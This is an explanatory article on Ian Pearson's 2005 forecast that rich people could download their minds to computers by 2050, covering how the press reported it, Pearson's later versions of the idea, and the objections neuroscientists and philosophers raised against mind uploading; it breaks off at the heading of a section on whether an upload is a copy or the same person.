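# Ian Pearson's 2005 prediction that human minds could be downloaded to computers by 2050

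## The 2005 interview and how it was reported

On 22 May 2005 The Observer, a London Sunday newspaper, published an interview with Ian Pearson, the futurologist of the British telephone company BT. Pearson predicted that by 2050 people with enough money would be able to download their minds into a computer and so carry on after their bodies had died. The news agency AFP put out a summary the same day, and within a week CNN, several technology sites and a few bloggers had passed it on.

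The idea is usually called mind uploading, which means copying or moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Reporters in 2005 wrote "downloading", which means the same thing here. The neuroscientist David Eagleman also used that word in *Silicon Immortality* (Eagleman, 2009), where he expects people to "download the conscious mind into a computer". A neurologist writing for The NESS (2007), a sceptics' society in New England, used the term "continuity" for the question of whether the uploaded mind is the same person or only a duplicate. Uploading is a way to survive if it is the same person, but if it is a duplicate, the original person dies and a double takes over.

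### Pearson's job

Pearson studied at Queen's University in Belfast, worked for four years at Shorts Missile Systems and joined BT's laboratories in 1985, according to *Profile* in the trade magazine Travolution. He started as a performance analyst and later worked in network design, cybernetics and mobile systems. He was BT's full-time futurologist from 1991 to 2007, according to *Pearson, Ian*, his fellow's entry at the World Academy of Art and Science.

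A futurologist forecasts technology and its effects for an employer. Pearson told Travolution that forecasting was like driving through fog, where you may misread a shape in the distance but would be foolish not to look out of the window. He said he specialised in the long term and hoped to be "retired before anyone proves me wrong". He listed machine consciousness among his projects at the time.

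*Interview of BT Futurologist Ian Pearson* (Nova, 2006) excerpts an interview in which Pearson described his method. He watched what researchers were working on, guessed which products companies might build from it in a decade or so, and asked whether anyone would want them. He rejected bad ideas using only "ordinary everyday common sense and some business intuition", and gave the example of a home network that lets you close the curtains from the office. This is mostly a test of demand, which mind uploading passes easily because a great many people want to avoid death. The method's ability to judge whether anyone can build the technology depends on how well the forecaster knows the research. Pearson said in the same interview that he had stopped keeping up in about 1993 or 1994, and since then had only tried not to fall too far behind.

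BT wanted long-range forecasts for its planning. Around 2000, its head of research, Peter Cochrane, told the American magazine Signal that his office kept a calendar of expected technologies running to 2040 (AFCEA's *British Researchers Plan Future Electronic Society*). Pearson was therefore doing his ordinary job when The Observer interviewed him. Talking to the press was a large part of that job, and Travolution counted more than 250 television and radio appearances.

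### What he predicted

The fullest agency version is AFP's *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005). Pearson's central forecast was "If you're rich enough then by 2050 it's feasible"; the poor would probably have to wait until 2075 or 2080, when it would be routine. Dying would then be "not a major career problem", a line that many who retold the story kept. He said that he and his colleagues were "very serious about it" and pointed to how fast computers were improving, using Sony's new PlayStation as his example.

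Pearson also thought it possible to build a conscious computer with superhuman intelligence before 2020, though he granted that not everyone agreed. He called consciousness "just another sense, effectively", and said he was trying to work out how to design it. One of his main reasons was to give computers emotions. If he was on an aeroplane, he wanted its computer to be more terrified of crashing than he was, so that it would do everything it could to stay in the air.

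AFP's summary makes the two forecasts look more closely connected than they are. Someone could build a conscious computer and still have no way to read the contents of a particular person's brain. AFP quoted nothing from Pearson on how the reading would work.

In August 2005, three months after the interview, Ian Neild and Pearson edited a new edition of BT's published list of coming technologies. *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005) gives dates for hundreds of developments but does not include downloading a mind by 2050. It lists an "artificial brain" and a "brain in jar" under the 2040s. The closest match to what Pearson had told The Observer is in an appendix of wild cards, which gives the earliest year in which each might happen. The appendix gives 2075 for both "Immortality chip - people move into cyberspace" and time travel.

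Pearson may have changed his mind over the summer, but I doubt that a list of this kind can settle it. The entry could be an old one, since Neild and Pearson credit the wild cards to an idea of the American futurist John Petersen and drew on the previous edition for the timeline as a whole. They also told readers that they were "just saying they are possible". Still, anyone who checked BT's published timeline for the newspaper's 2050 date would not have found it there.

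### The Soul Catcher

BT had promised something like immortality once before. In the summer of 1996 Chris Winter, the head of its artificial life team, described a chip that surgeons would implant behind the eye to record everything a person saw, felt and thought over a lifetime. He called it the Soul Catcher and expected it within 30 years. "This is the end of death," he said, according to The Irish Times' *A la recherche du temps perdu*. He thought the recording, combined with a record of the person's genes, would be enough to recreate someone "physically, emotionally and spiritually".

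The amount BT spent on this is uncertain. The Irish Times cited unnamed industry observers who put it at about £20 million, almost 7 per cent of the company's research budget. *Artificial intelligence and the dream of eternal life*, Tiso's essay for the Wellcome Collection in London, gives a figure of £40 million without citing a source.

Tiso also connects Pearson with the project, crediting him with an estimate of how much information a human brain processes in a lifetime: 10 terabytes, or 10 trillion bytes. That equals the 10 million megabytes which BT's researchers expected a single chip to hold. (The essay goes on to quote an equivalent in floppy disks that runs to seven quadrillion. At 1.4 megabytes a disk the answer is about 7.1 million, so somebody multiplied by a billion too many.)

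The estimate of 10 trillion bytes works out to roughly 4 kilobytes, or 32 kilobits, a second over an 80-year life of about 2.5 billion seconds. A standard digital telephone line uses twice that to carry one voice. The rate is enough for a compressed sound recording of a life, perhaps with a small picture now and then. It seems very optimistic to expect it to capture every thought and sensation as well.

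Ten terabytes is far too little to describe a brain. The neuroscientist Keith Kendrick put the number of connections between the brain's nerve cells at one quadrillion (Kendrick (2005), in *So just how does a brain work and can we design machines*). Ten terabytes would provide less than a tenth of a bit for each connection, and recording only whether a connection is strong or weak takes a whole bit. The Soul Catcher would therefore have recorded what happened to a person, whereas the machine in Pearson's 2005 forecast would have to go on thinking and respond to new events, as the person's brain does.

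Winter had blurred that difference, and some people objected. An Open University professor told the Guardian that the recording would be meaningless. The Independent's *Don't believe what you read in the papers* called the Guardian's front-page story "breathlessly gullible" and mocked the photograph of Winter's team in blue clean-room suits. A columnist writing that September thought the popular press had been awed, and asked who would watch the recordings, since each would take a lifetime to view (Science Musings' *Immortality for everyone on a chip of silicon* (1996)). The same column used the phrase "electronic immortality", as Pearson later did, for a mind that keeps running on computers after the body dies.

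By the next spring, Pearson was the one explaining BT's predictions to the newspapers. *Future Tech* (MikeRose, 1997), a post to a mailing list, summarised a Daily Telegraph report in which Pearson commented on an artificial brain due in 2037 and small enough for brain transplants. MikeRose recalled the Soul Catcher as BT's previous effort and asked whether the company had "gone absolutely mad". The date for the artificial brain later changed to 2035 in the calendar that Cochrane's office kept around 2000, and to some time in the 2040s in the 2005 timeline.

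### The story in the press

Pearson called mind downloading "feasible" by 2050, but only for people with enough money. AFP opened its report by saying that death could become a thing of the past by the middle of the century, which does not follow from anything the agency quoted. On Pearson's dates, most people would go on dying until at least 2075.

The next day, the Daily Star, a newspaper in Dhaka, printed a shortened version of AFP's text under a headline based on the agency's opening, *Death could be a thing of past by 2050*. The headline includes "could", and the article's second sentence mentions the rich. But the cuts removed Pearson's explanation that he was extrapolating from the rate at which computers were evolving, and his remark that not everyone agreed with him about conscious machines.

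AFP made a smaller mistake in the same report. It said the technology might remain available only to the rich "for a decade or two more", but the dates Pearson gave a few paragraphs later put the gap at 25 to 30 years.

CNN stated the prediction more firmly than AFP. Its report survives in a copy that ReturnOfDOOK (2005), a member of a forum for fans of the musician Prince, pasted there under the title *Brain Downloads "possibly by 2050"*. CNN began by saying that downloading a brain to a supercomputer "will be possible" by mid-century, and used the word "feasible" only in a later quotation. It also dropped the phrase "not everyone agrees". But CNN included material that AFP had not used. Pearson expected people to spend more and more of their time in computer-generated worlds by 2020, with links to the nervous system that would let them shake hands at a distance. He also wanted "a complete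 global debate" on whether anyone should build machines as smart as people.

The technology sites followed on 23 and 24 May. BetaNews' *Excuse Me, I Have To Download* reported the story seriously despite its title and included the call for a debate, but it described a conscious computer as arriving by 2020 "based on current technologies", whereas Pearson's whole argument was about how fast the technology was changing. Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future* joked that the uploaded population would ride light cycles and play deadly frisbee, with Bill Gates as their king. It also predicted that the rich would keep the technology to themselves for "a few decades", which is closer to what Pearson said than AFP's version.

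TechSpot jokingly rewrote the item as a first-person plan for galactic domination, which included the claim that the wealthy "will be able to download their consciousness into computers by 2050". The Kurzweil Library's *Digital Immortality* (2005), an entry in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's news digest, contains the same words and credits them to a site called GeekInformed. This version omits "feasible" and changes Pearson's "mind" to "consciousness", a more specific and more contentious word. Nobody need have meant to exaggerate, since people were copying from each other in a hurry.

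Most of these writers were amused, though CNN and BetaNews reported the prediction straight. Open disbelief came only from readers. On the Prince forum, one member called the PlayStation comparison a joke, and another made up a quotation from a 1950s thinker promising floating cars and meals in pill form. A third found the talk of machines as smart as people "kind of scary". Whatfettle's *2050-Immortality* (2005) suggested that BT had started selling eternal life because telephone calls were getting cheaper. Sahin (2005), a blogger in Turkey, reproduced CNN's text and the caption to its picture of a brain scan. A reader in Dhaka took the forecast seriously and wrote in alarm to The Daily Star (*Superman or supercomputer*, 2005), hoping only that futurologists might be wrong as often as weather forecasters.

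The five outlets, AFP, CNN, BetaNews, Engadget and TechSpot, each relied on a single interview with Pearson, and none quoted a scientist from outside BT. In 1996, the Guardian had included a professor who disagreed.

The Canadian writer Edward Willett came closest to offering a second opinion. In *Copying consciousness*, he wrote that Pearson's view was "not a universally held opinion" and outlined an argument that quantum effects make consciousness impossible to copy, though he named no scientist who held that view. He spent more of the column on *Mindscan*, a new novel by Robert J. Sawyer in which rich people who are old or dying have their minds copied into android bodies. The android takes over the person's life, while the original, still conscious, goes to a resort on the far side of the moon to die. Willett asked what would happen if the original had second thoughts and what rights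 each of the two would have, questions that the news reports had not raised. In a separate post, *Download your brain by 2050?*, Willett (2005) complained that the press had ignored Sawyer as a mere "science fiction writer" while giving space to a futurologist with much the same idea and date.

A reporter could easily have found a neuroscientist to consult that week. On 26 May, four days after the interview appeared, Kendrick gave a public lecture at Gresham College in London on whether anyone could design machines to work like brains in the next 50 to 100 years.

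## Why Pearson thought a mind could move to a computer

Pearson made his case in the 2005 interview, in an essay from his early years as BT's futurologist, and later in other interviews and on his blog. He argued, roughly, that computers would soon have as much processing power as a brain, and that engineers could make them conscious because he saw consciousness as a kind of sense. A two-way link would join people's brains to computers, and their minds would move across it. The rich would do this first, and the price would fall until nearly everyone could. Pearson had evidence that computers were getting faster and that machines could pick up signals from nerves, but he assumed most of the rest.

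### Processing power

Pearson cited the PlayStation 3 as evidence of computing speed. According to AFP, he said it was 35 times as powerful as the console it replaced and "one percent as powerful as a human brain". BetaNews reported that he also told The Observer the PlayStation 5 would "probably" match the brain.

Going from 1 per cent to 100 per cent is a hundredfold gain. The PlayStation 5 would come two generations after the PlayStation 3, so each generation had to bring a tenfold gain, which was modest compared with the 35-fold gain Pearson had just cited for Sony's latest console. A hundredfold gain is about 6.6 doublings, which would take ten years if computers doubled in power every 18 months, a common rule of thumb at the time. This is consistent with BT's timeline of August 2005, in which Neild and Pearson expected a desktop computer as fast as the brain between 2013 and 2017.

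Neither AFP nor BetaNews explained how Pearson had measured the brain's power, but his 2050 date could have held even if his figure was badly wrong. If the brain were a thousand times as powerful as he thought, computers would need ten more doublings, which take 15 years, and would catch up in the early 2030s. Pearson told The Observer that "45 years is a hell of a long time in IT," and he was right, provided the doublings continued.

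If a games console could match the brain by about 2015, processing speed does not explain why it would take another 35 years before anyone could download a mind. Pearson said he got to 2050 by drawing "the timelines", but a timeline of processing power cannot give a date for a step that depends on understanding the brain.

### Consciousness as a sense

A computer as fast as a brain is not necessarily a mind. Pearson's answer was that consciousness is "just another sense, effectively". If he was right, engineers might be able to build it, much as they build cameras and microphones. BetaNews quoted him saying that he and his colleagues were "already looking at how you might structure a computer that could become conscious", but gave no details.

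Pearson (2018) described his theory of consciousness in a post on the blog Lifeboat News, about 20 years after his first talk on the subject. In his theory, consciousness arises when a network of neurons senses something, such as light or sound, and also senses its own sensing as it happens. This requires feedback loops, connections that carry the network's output back to its input. The loops make the signal linger for a moment, which gives the network a short-term memory and enough time to register what it is doing. Pearson thought that artificial networks that pass signals only from input to output could become extremely intelligent but never conscious.

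"I may be talking nonsense of course," Pearson added. The theory gives a reason why a network might be able to monitor itself, but not why such a network should feel anything, so this step is still an assumption.

In the same post, Pearson wrote that no digital neural network could become conscious, which is a problem for electronic immortality. He agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that the neurons probably had to be analog, working with continuously varying signals rather than ones and zeros. But a PlayStation is digital, and so are the servers of Amazon and Google, the companies Pearson named the following month as possible hosts for the minds of the dead. By his theory, a mind on their servers would be intelligent but not conscious unless the companies switched to analog machines.

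### Linking the brain to a computer

Pearson had explained the link about ten years before the Observer interview, in *Future Branches on the Human Tree*. The essay has no date, but he refers to 1995 as the present. The website hosting it names only Pearson, though he writes as "we" throughout and may have had co-authors at BT.

Pearson pointed out that researchers had already made silicon chips that connect to human nerve cells, and that others had detected and recognised thoughts without touching the body. This is evidence that machines can read something from a brain, though far from everything in it. He admitted that nobody had yet put a thought into a human, but wrote that it did "not seem unreasonable to assume it can be done", perhaps with electric fields.

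Pearson expected a "full duplex mind link", using the telephone engineer's term for a line that carries signals both ways at once. He thought it would come perhaps just a few years after computers equalled human intelligence, which he expected them to surpass around 2015. Neild and Pearson's 2005 timeline includes some stages that the newspaper reports left out. It lists thought recognition as an everyday way to control computers for 2016 to 2020, a "full direct brain link" for the 2020s and brain "add-ons" for the 2030s.

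By 2016 Pearson had a method in mind, which he described in Maxim's *Meet the Man Who Sees Networked Brains, Virtual Immortality, and Endless Orgasms*. An injection would send tiny particles through the bloodstream into the brain, where they would attach to neurons, pick up their electrical signals and pass these to computers outside. He said no surgeon would have to open the skull to implant a chip. He also expected people to get answers from a network by thinking of a question. That would require sending signals into the brain, but the particles he described only send them out. His closest proposal to an input device was "active skin", a layer of electronic capsules the size of skin cells that would replay recorded sensations through the nerves.

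Electronics tend to get cheaper, and Pearson assumed that a connection to the brain would too. His 2005 dates implied that the poor would wait 25 to 30 years longer than the rich. Stewart reports in *Futurologist Predicts Human Immortality Might Be Closer Than You Think* that Pearson told The Sun, a London tabloid, in February 2018 that the wait would be 10 to 15 years. Stewart does not explain why Pearson shortened his estimate.

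### From *Homo cyberneticus* to *Homo machinus*

In the BT essay, Pearson explained a mind's move from brain to computer as a sequence of new human species, in which linking the two was only the first step. *Homo cyberneticus* is an ordinary person who uses a link to outside computers as an aid to thought. Pearson expected machines to be much cleverer than people by then, so anyone with a link would have a great advantage over those who refused one, whom he named *Homo ludditus*. *Homo hybridus* has both the link and altered genes, perhaps selected to make the body work better with the electronics.

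As the link improved, most of the intelligence of *Homo hybridus* would be in the machine. The body would become redundant, and its death would be "a minor inconvenience". The 2005 joke about careers made much the same point. What remained would be *Homo machinus*, which would have no body of its own, could be in many places at once and could travel at the speed of light. Pearson imagined sending it to other stars inside tiny shells, with machines on board that would build it a body on arrival.

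This is gradual migration, in which the mind moves to computers bit by bit through a permanent link, without anyone scanning the brain and switching on a copy. It appeals largely because there is no single moment when the person stops and a duplicate starts, although philosophers disagree about whether the same person survives.

In the same essay, Pearson also described another way to survive death. People with a link would copy their minds as "a backup in case of accident", and after a death the copy would wait for a new body or an android. Copies could also be active during the person's life, as alter egos that tried out other decisions or personalities and took turns using robot bodies. A backup therefore allows two versions of someone to exist at once, whereas gradual migration involves only one mind, spread across the brain and the machine.

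Making a backup means reading out everything in the brain that matters. Gradual migration, in which the mind is supposed to move over simply because people use the link, would also require getting memories out of the brain, and the essay doesn't explain how that would happen. Suppose someone adds outside computers with 99 times the processing power of the brain, which would take about 6.6 more doublings, or another ten years, after computers match the brain. The computers would then provide 99 per cent of the combined processing power, but adding them would not have moved anything out of the brain. When the brain died, only 1 per cent of the processing would stop, but the person could lose every memory from before the link.

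### Later versions

Pearson alternated between copying and migration in the years that followed. In an April 2010 blog post, which The Future Café (2010) republished, he again compared forecasting to looking through fog. He put the limit of reasonable visibility at about 30 years. Electronic immortality was further away, but he counted it among a few "bright lights" that a forecaster could already see, along with conscious machines and full links to the brain. He also wrote that details become visible only up close, which fits the 2005 interview, where he gave a date but no method.

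IFLScience's *Are Humans Really On The Brink Of Achieving Immortality?* (2018) quotes a 2011 video in which Pearson said that within 50 years "you can download your entire mind onto a computer and store it forever". Storing a mind sounds like making a backup. Fifty years from 2011 is 2061, not 2050, though he was probably using a round number. He said he did not normally talk about things so far ahead because people "just think you're being wacky".

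In the 2016 interview, Maxim described minds uploaded to a server. Pearson said people might have to share an android with others who wanted to go on living in the physical world, and that otherwise "you're basically a brain in a jar in a big call center". He also suggested another form of copying, in which a replica of a brain, built from nanotechnology circuits and small enough to fit on a pinhead, would crew a tiny spaceship.

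By the time Pearson spoke to The Sun in February 2018, downloading was part of a wider prediction that people might renew their bodies with genetic engineering and new organs, live through androids, or live entirely in a simulated world. He thought the androids would arrive well before anyone could rejuvenate a body at will. Stewart reported that using one would be like "renting a car", with the person's mind in the cloud.

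He also told The Sun that readers under 40 were "probably not going to die unless you get a nasty disease", according to Fox News' *Want to live forever*. His own dates make this doubtful. Someone aged 39 in 2018 will be 71 in 2050, an age most people in rich countries reach, but only the very rich could buy the technology then. Others that age would wait another 10 to 15 years, until they were 81 to 86, and many people die before that.

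Pearson gave his clearest account of gradual migration on his blog in July 2018. People would keep adding outside computing power to their brains until, by about 2050, "99 per cent of your mind is running on external IT", as quoted in Robotics & Automation News' *You too can become a robot and live forever*. When the body died, the remaining 1 per cent would stop, but the person would connect to an android, attend the funeral and carry on. Pearson wrote that the mind "isn't uploaded, it simply grows into the new platform seamlessly", according to VRROOM's *In 2050, We Will Attend Our Own Funerals*, a repost of Mail Online's report.

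Pearson had therefore kept the 2050 date from his 2005 prediction but dropped the download. He also promised somewhat less. The android was "just a temporary front end", and the mind would last only while the servers kept running it. "Not truly immortal," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Fox News' *Eternal life on the horizon?*, "but at least you don't cease to exist the moment your body stops working." People without enough savings might have to wait until 2060 or later for a cheaper android. In the post as quoted, Pearson still does not explain how memories would get out of the old brain, since "It simply grows" describes only the result.

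### Who would own the mind

Pearson spent much of the July 2018 post warning that people might lose ownership of their minds. "You may in fact no longer own your mind. Oh dear!" he wrote, according to Fox News. He thought a company such as Amazon, Google, Facebook or Apple would probably run the computers that held the minds, and that the customer would have agreed to a long contract, perhaps without reading it.

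He gave several examples, which VRROOM includes. The company might copy someone's mind and sell altered versions to different markets, or install it in home-help robots. Each copy would remember being the customer but would now work without pay. An employer might gain similar control over its staff through a medical plan, and a family might keep running the mind of a relative who wanted to stop. He thought someone could end up "unable to die, stuck forever as just a corporate asset".

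The warning is the most carefully argued part of the post because it adds only one assumption to the forecast, that most people will rent the computers they live on. People already rent storage and computing power. But the warning undermines the contrast Pearson drew between growing into a computer and uploading to one. If a company can copy a mind on its servers like any other file, a person who moved there gradually can still end up with duplicates.

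### How the press judged it in 2018

Some reporters missed that contrast. Vandette (2018), in *Futurist says your memories could be sold like Facebook data*, described electronic immortality as storing memories like computer files in the cloud and then putting "your brain in a new Android". Pearson had written that nothing was uploaded, and in his account the brain is dead by then. Robotics & Automation News thought he was probably talking about digital clones. It found his insights "fascinating", if not entirely new, and said the technology to replicate humans in highly accurate detail already existed. Its evidence was 3D printing with a flesh-like material, which could at best reproduce the android's exterior.

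After the interview with The Sun, IFLScience made the most serious attempt to check the claim. It looked at brain-computer interfaces, devices that link a brain to a computer by reading its signals or sending signals into it. Some patients with paralysis or amputations could already control a computer or an artificial limb with an implant, and some who could not move at all could answer yes or no. IFLScience said these devices read either one region of the brain or a very clear signal, and that one able to follow someone composing French poetry was "quite far off". It still concluded that Pearson's predictions might be reasonable, given the field's progress over 20 years. Pearson also argued from the pace of progress to a date, and both arguments are weak because being able to read a yes or no gives little idea of how long it will take to read a whole mind.

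IFLScience and Stewart repeated Pearson's claim that he is right about 85 per cent of the time when looking 10 to 15 years ahead. Even if that figure is correct, it does not apply to this forecast, because 2050 was 32 years away in 2018.

Mail Online quoted scientists who rejected the idea, which none of the main outlets had done in 2005. VRROOM's copy includes a background section on uploading with scornful remarks from two neuroscientists, Michael Hendricks and Miguel Nicolelis. Both were talking about such technologies in general, and neither mentioned Pearson or his claim that a mind could move without being uploaded.

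Pearson was still discussing the subject in an August 2021 interview for One Giant Leap's *Will We Become Immortal Androids?* (2021). The forecast returned to the news in June 2025, when the Jamaica Gleaner published *Futurologist says the rich and famous could live forever by 2050* (2025) under the heading "Stranger than Fiction". The predicted date was still 2050, and Pearson still expected mind downloading to be "only really" for the rich and famous by then.

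## Why neuroscientists and other critics doubted it

Most of the scientists who have argued against mind uploading were responding to a film, a reader's question or Ray Kurzweil, who expects uploading by 2045. A few people answered BT or Pearson directly, and their complaints were narrower.

### Replies to BT and to Pearson

The Open University professor who called the Soul Catcher's recording meaningless said that to make sense of it, you would have to understand what was happening in "millions of nerve cells across the brain". The Irish Times printed his name as Ken Rose, but he was probably Steven Rose, a professor at the Open University from 1969. Rose's online profile, *Steven Rose*, describes his research, mostly in day-old chicks, on how changes in the connections between neurons encode memories. The complaint fits that research, because a chip on the optic nerve would record what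 the eye sent to the brain but not the changes by which the brain remembers it.

In *Enhanced memory?* (1997), the Oxford neuroscientist Susan Greenfield found the Soul Catcher "unpersuasive" because people don't store memories as separate facts. She imagined a day in Bournemouth with her Auntie Flo. A machine could store the facts of the trip, which would be the same for both of them, but each would remember the day differently. The argument is weaker against Pearson's 2005 forecast, because a machine that ran Greenfield's whole mind would also have her point of view.

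After Pearson suggested in Times Higher Education that faster reverse engineering of the brain would help to produce conscious machines by 2020, Greg Michaelson replied there in a June 2009 letter, *Tongue-tied 2*. He wrote that 47 years after Arthur C. Clarke predicted artificial intelligence by the mid-1990s, "we're still nowhere near it". Michaelson thought the main obstacle was giving machines a grasp of what words mean in the real world, and he wanted research on meaning to have the same priority as the Human Genome Project.

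Michaelson was right to doubt the date, since no machine that scientists generally accept as conscious had appeared by 2020. His reason now looks weaker, because computers can hold long conversations in ordinary language, and engineers achieved this mainly by training them on enormous amounts of text, without first developing a theory of meaning. His letter was about conscious machines and did not mention moving a person's mind into one.

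Mail Online's 2018 story quoted two neuroscientists on uploading in general. One, Michael Hendricks of McGill University, objected on moral grounds. According to VRROOM, he hoped future people would be appalled that the richest people in history had tried "to live forever on the backs of their descendants". That objection doesn't imply that uploading will fail. The other neuroscientist, Miguel Nicolelis, thought uploading would never work.

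### Speed without knowledge

Pearson based his 2005 argument on the speed of computers, but copying a mind also requires knowing what to copy. In 2012 researchers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California used a supercomputer to simulate about 530 billion neurons, roughly five times as many as a human brain contains. The simulation ran about 1,500 times slower than a brain, according to Knowing Neurons' *Uploading the Brain* (2018), and the researchers said it was not biologically realistic. A machine 1,500 times faster would have matched the brain's speed without reproducing anyone's mind.

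The physicist Richard Jones concluded in Soft Machines' *Your mind will not be uploaded*, written after the release of the film *Transcendence*, that nobody then alive would be uploaded. He used a practical test, counting a simulation as an upload if its outputs were indistinguishable from those of the brain it copied. He was less sure that uploading would always be impossible, though he remained sceptical.

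Jones started with the connectome, the map of a brain's neurons and their connections. He thought scientists would probably map a whole human brain within decades, but only a dead one. The thinnest fibres are a few hundred nanometres across, so researchers have to cut the tissue into thin sections and image them with an electron microscope. A magnetic resonance scanner can image a living brain, but only down to about a millimetre, which is thousands of times too coarse. Some supporters of uploading propose sending tiny robots through the brain to read it from inside, much like the particles Pearson proposed in 2016. Jones thought such devices would be far harder to build than their supporters expect.

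Even a perfect map of the brain's connections would not show what the brain was doing. Each synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, behaves slightly differently, and its behaviour changes as the person learns. Someone simulating a particular brain would need to measure those differences at every synapse, and Jones says there are between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion of them. The computational neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall told Knowing Neurons that neurons also store memories by changing how easily they fire, which a map of connections would not show. The neuroscientist Kenneth D. Miller wrote in the New York Times that mapping connections "falls far short of the goal of reconstructing a mind", in a passage quoted in Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015).

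Jones's most important argument is that simulating a brain may require more physical detail than simulating a computer chip. No two phone processors are identical atom for atom, but engineers can accurately simulate one on another computer because they designed its circuits to produce the same ones and zeros despite small physical differences. The simulation needs only the ones and zeros. Nobody designed the brain, and Jones sees no reason to expect it to have a similar level at which small physical differences can be ignored. The brain's signals also keep changing the parts that carry them.

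Jones argues that the basic unit of processing in the brain is the molecule. A neuron fires when proteins in its membrane change shape and let charged atoms through. Other proteins release the chemicals that cross a synapse, and others strengthen or weaken the connection to form a memory. A complete copy would therefore have to record which molecules were present, where they were and what state they were in. Jones thinks no foreseeable advance in computing would make a simulation at that scale possible. Pearson's date could still be right if he had underestimated the brain's processing power a thousandfold, but probably not if Jones is correct.

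In *When will I be able to upload my brain to a computer?*, the cognitive neuroscientist Guillaume Thierry answered a 59-year-old reader who hoped to live long enough to do so. He first considered how much storage it would take. Researchers in Seattle had needed two petabytes, or two million gigabytes, to record the neurons and connections in one cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Thierry gives the volume of a man's brain as about 1.26 million cubic millimetres, so recording it in the same detail would take about 2.5 million petabytes. That would fill 250 million of the chips BT envisaged for the Soul Catcher.

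Knowing Neurons cites an estimate by the psychologist Paul Reber that the human brain can store about 2.5 petabytes of information, a million times less than a detailed picture of its tissue would take up. Nobody knows how to extract the stored information from such a picture, or whether 2.5 petabytes would be enough to run a mind.

Thierry also pointed out that studying the brain's structure and studying its function require different methods. To learn what kind of signal passes between two neurons, researchers use molecular and genetic tests, which slice and dye the tissue and may spoil it for mapping. He knew of no method that collects both kinds of information at once. If the scan destroys the brain, a person also has to choose when to have it, a choice that gradual migration would avoid. A scan at 20 would miss most of a person's life, and a scan at 80 might preserve dementia.

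Supporters of uploading reply that they need a good enough copy of the brain, not a full theory of the mind. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom took this view in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in enough detail that the simulation behaves as that brain would. They argued that engineers would need a detailed record of the brain's small parts and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. If the engineers got both right, the simulation would reproduce the brain's thinking even if nobody understood how that thinking worked.

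The neuroscientist Randal Koene told Knowing Neurons that an emulation would run a person's thoughts much as a developer runs phone software on a desktop computer. He also compared it to a neural prosthesis, a device that takes over the function of a damaged part of the brain. Popular Science's *The Memory Hacker* (2007) reported that Theodore Berger at the University of Southern California had spent a decade building one. He was testing a memory chip on slices of rat brain and did not think he needed a grand theory of the mind to make it work.

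Koene's phone comparison is open to Jones's objection, because phone software works on a desktop computer only thanks to the clean digital level that Jones says brains lack. The prosthesis is a better example. Berger could measure the signals going into and out of a small piece of tissue, then build a chip to match. But an upload would need such measurements for the whole brain, including memories that might not show up in its activity during the measurements.

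The brain tolerates a good deal of damage and noise. Thierry says people lose 85,000 neurons a day from the age of 20, though mostly ones they were not using, and Jones himself stresses that water molecules constantly jostle the brain's proteins at random. People remain themselves through all of this, so a copy would not have to get every molecule right, which gives some support to Sandberg and Bostrom. But before engineers could estimate a date, they would still need to know which details they could leave out of every synapse at once.

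### Whether a computer can run a brain

Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, rejected uploading altogether. "Downloads will never happen," he told a scientific meeting in Boston in 2013, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. He was attacking Kurzweil, but he had also written several pioneering papers on brain-computer interfaces, the kind of device Pearson was counting on, so he almost certainly knew what they might do.

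His reason was that "the brain is not computable", which is a stronger claim than that it is complicated. A process is computable if some step-by-step procedure can work out its results, however long that takes. Mathematicians describe such procedures with the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. In *The human brain, the true creator of everything, cannot be simulated*, Nicolelis (2018) argues that no Turing machine could simulate the human brain. If he is right, faster computers would not make it possible.

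Nicolelis developed the case with Ronald Cicurel. Singularity Weblog's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* lists their arguments, which include a distinction between organisms and mechanisms and the claim that brains use a kind of information no program can capture. They also published 23 predictions that other scientists could use to test their theory of the brain. But an upload would not have to be exact, so to rule it out they would need to show that no program can approximate what neurons do closely enough to preserve a person, which is harder than showing that no program can match neurons perfectly.

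Other critics of uploading do not go that far. Jones thinks the brain is a computer, but one so unlike manufactured computers that comparing them misleads people. He suggested, very tentatively, that the randomness in the brain's molecules comes from quantum physics and might make uploading impossible in principle. A reader replied that this would rule out only certain kinds of machine, since another kind might have the same randomness. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2015), in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, defended the comparison outright. He granted that scientists had a poor record of comparing the brain to machines, as Descartes had thought of it as a hydraulic pump and Freud had compared it to a steam engine.

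Even if a computer could reproduce everything a brain does, it might still feel nothing. According to VRROOM, Nicolelis thought no number of computer chips would ever produce consciousness. Pearson partly agreed, since he wanted analog machines.

Functionalists disagree with both of them. They hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on whether the parts are cells or silicon. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) defends this view with a thought experiment. Tiny devices replace a person's neurons one at a time, and each device responds to every signal exactly as the old neuron did. The person's behaviour never changes, so someone who said they were conscious at the start will still say so when no neurons are left.

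Chalmers sees three possibilities for what happens to the person's experience. It might vanish all at once, but then replacing a single neuron, or a tiny part of one, would have to end all of it. It might fade, so that at some stage the person saw only in black and white while sincerely describing bright colours. He finds both very hard to believe, which leaves the third possibility, that experience continues throughout. He concludes that a good enough simulation of a conscious brain would be conscious too. He thinks simulating consciousness is like simulating a computer, which produces a real computer, rather than like simulating a rainstorm, which makes nothing wet.

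Chalmers has not proved this, and he accepts that the person could in theory end up with no experience. His argument also assumes perfect replacements for neurons. He says such an upload is impossible if a computer cannot simulate what a neuron does, so he has not answered Nicolelis on that point. But if engineers could make the replacements, it would be strange to believe that the person's mind would fade, and Pearson would not have needed to insist on analog machines.

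The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini is more sceptical than Chalmers at every stage. He thinks it implausible that anyone will build a realistic simulation of a human brain, or that such a simulation would have a conscious mind like the original's. He also thinks it false that the person would survive as the simulation.

Thierry raised a different objection, that a mind needs a body. A living brain constantly receives signals from the senses, the heart and the skin, and he doubted that a mind without them could function "even for a minute". Pearson's answer was to give the mind an android body. Thierry replied that artificial eyes and ears would never give the same sensations as a person's own. He may be right, but the sensations would not have to be identical, since people who lose their sight or a limb remain themselves.

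### A copy or the same person

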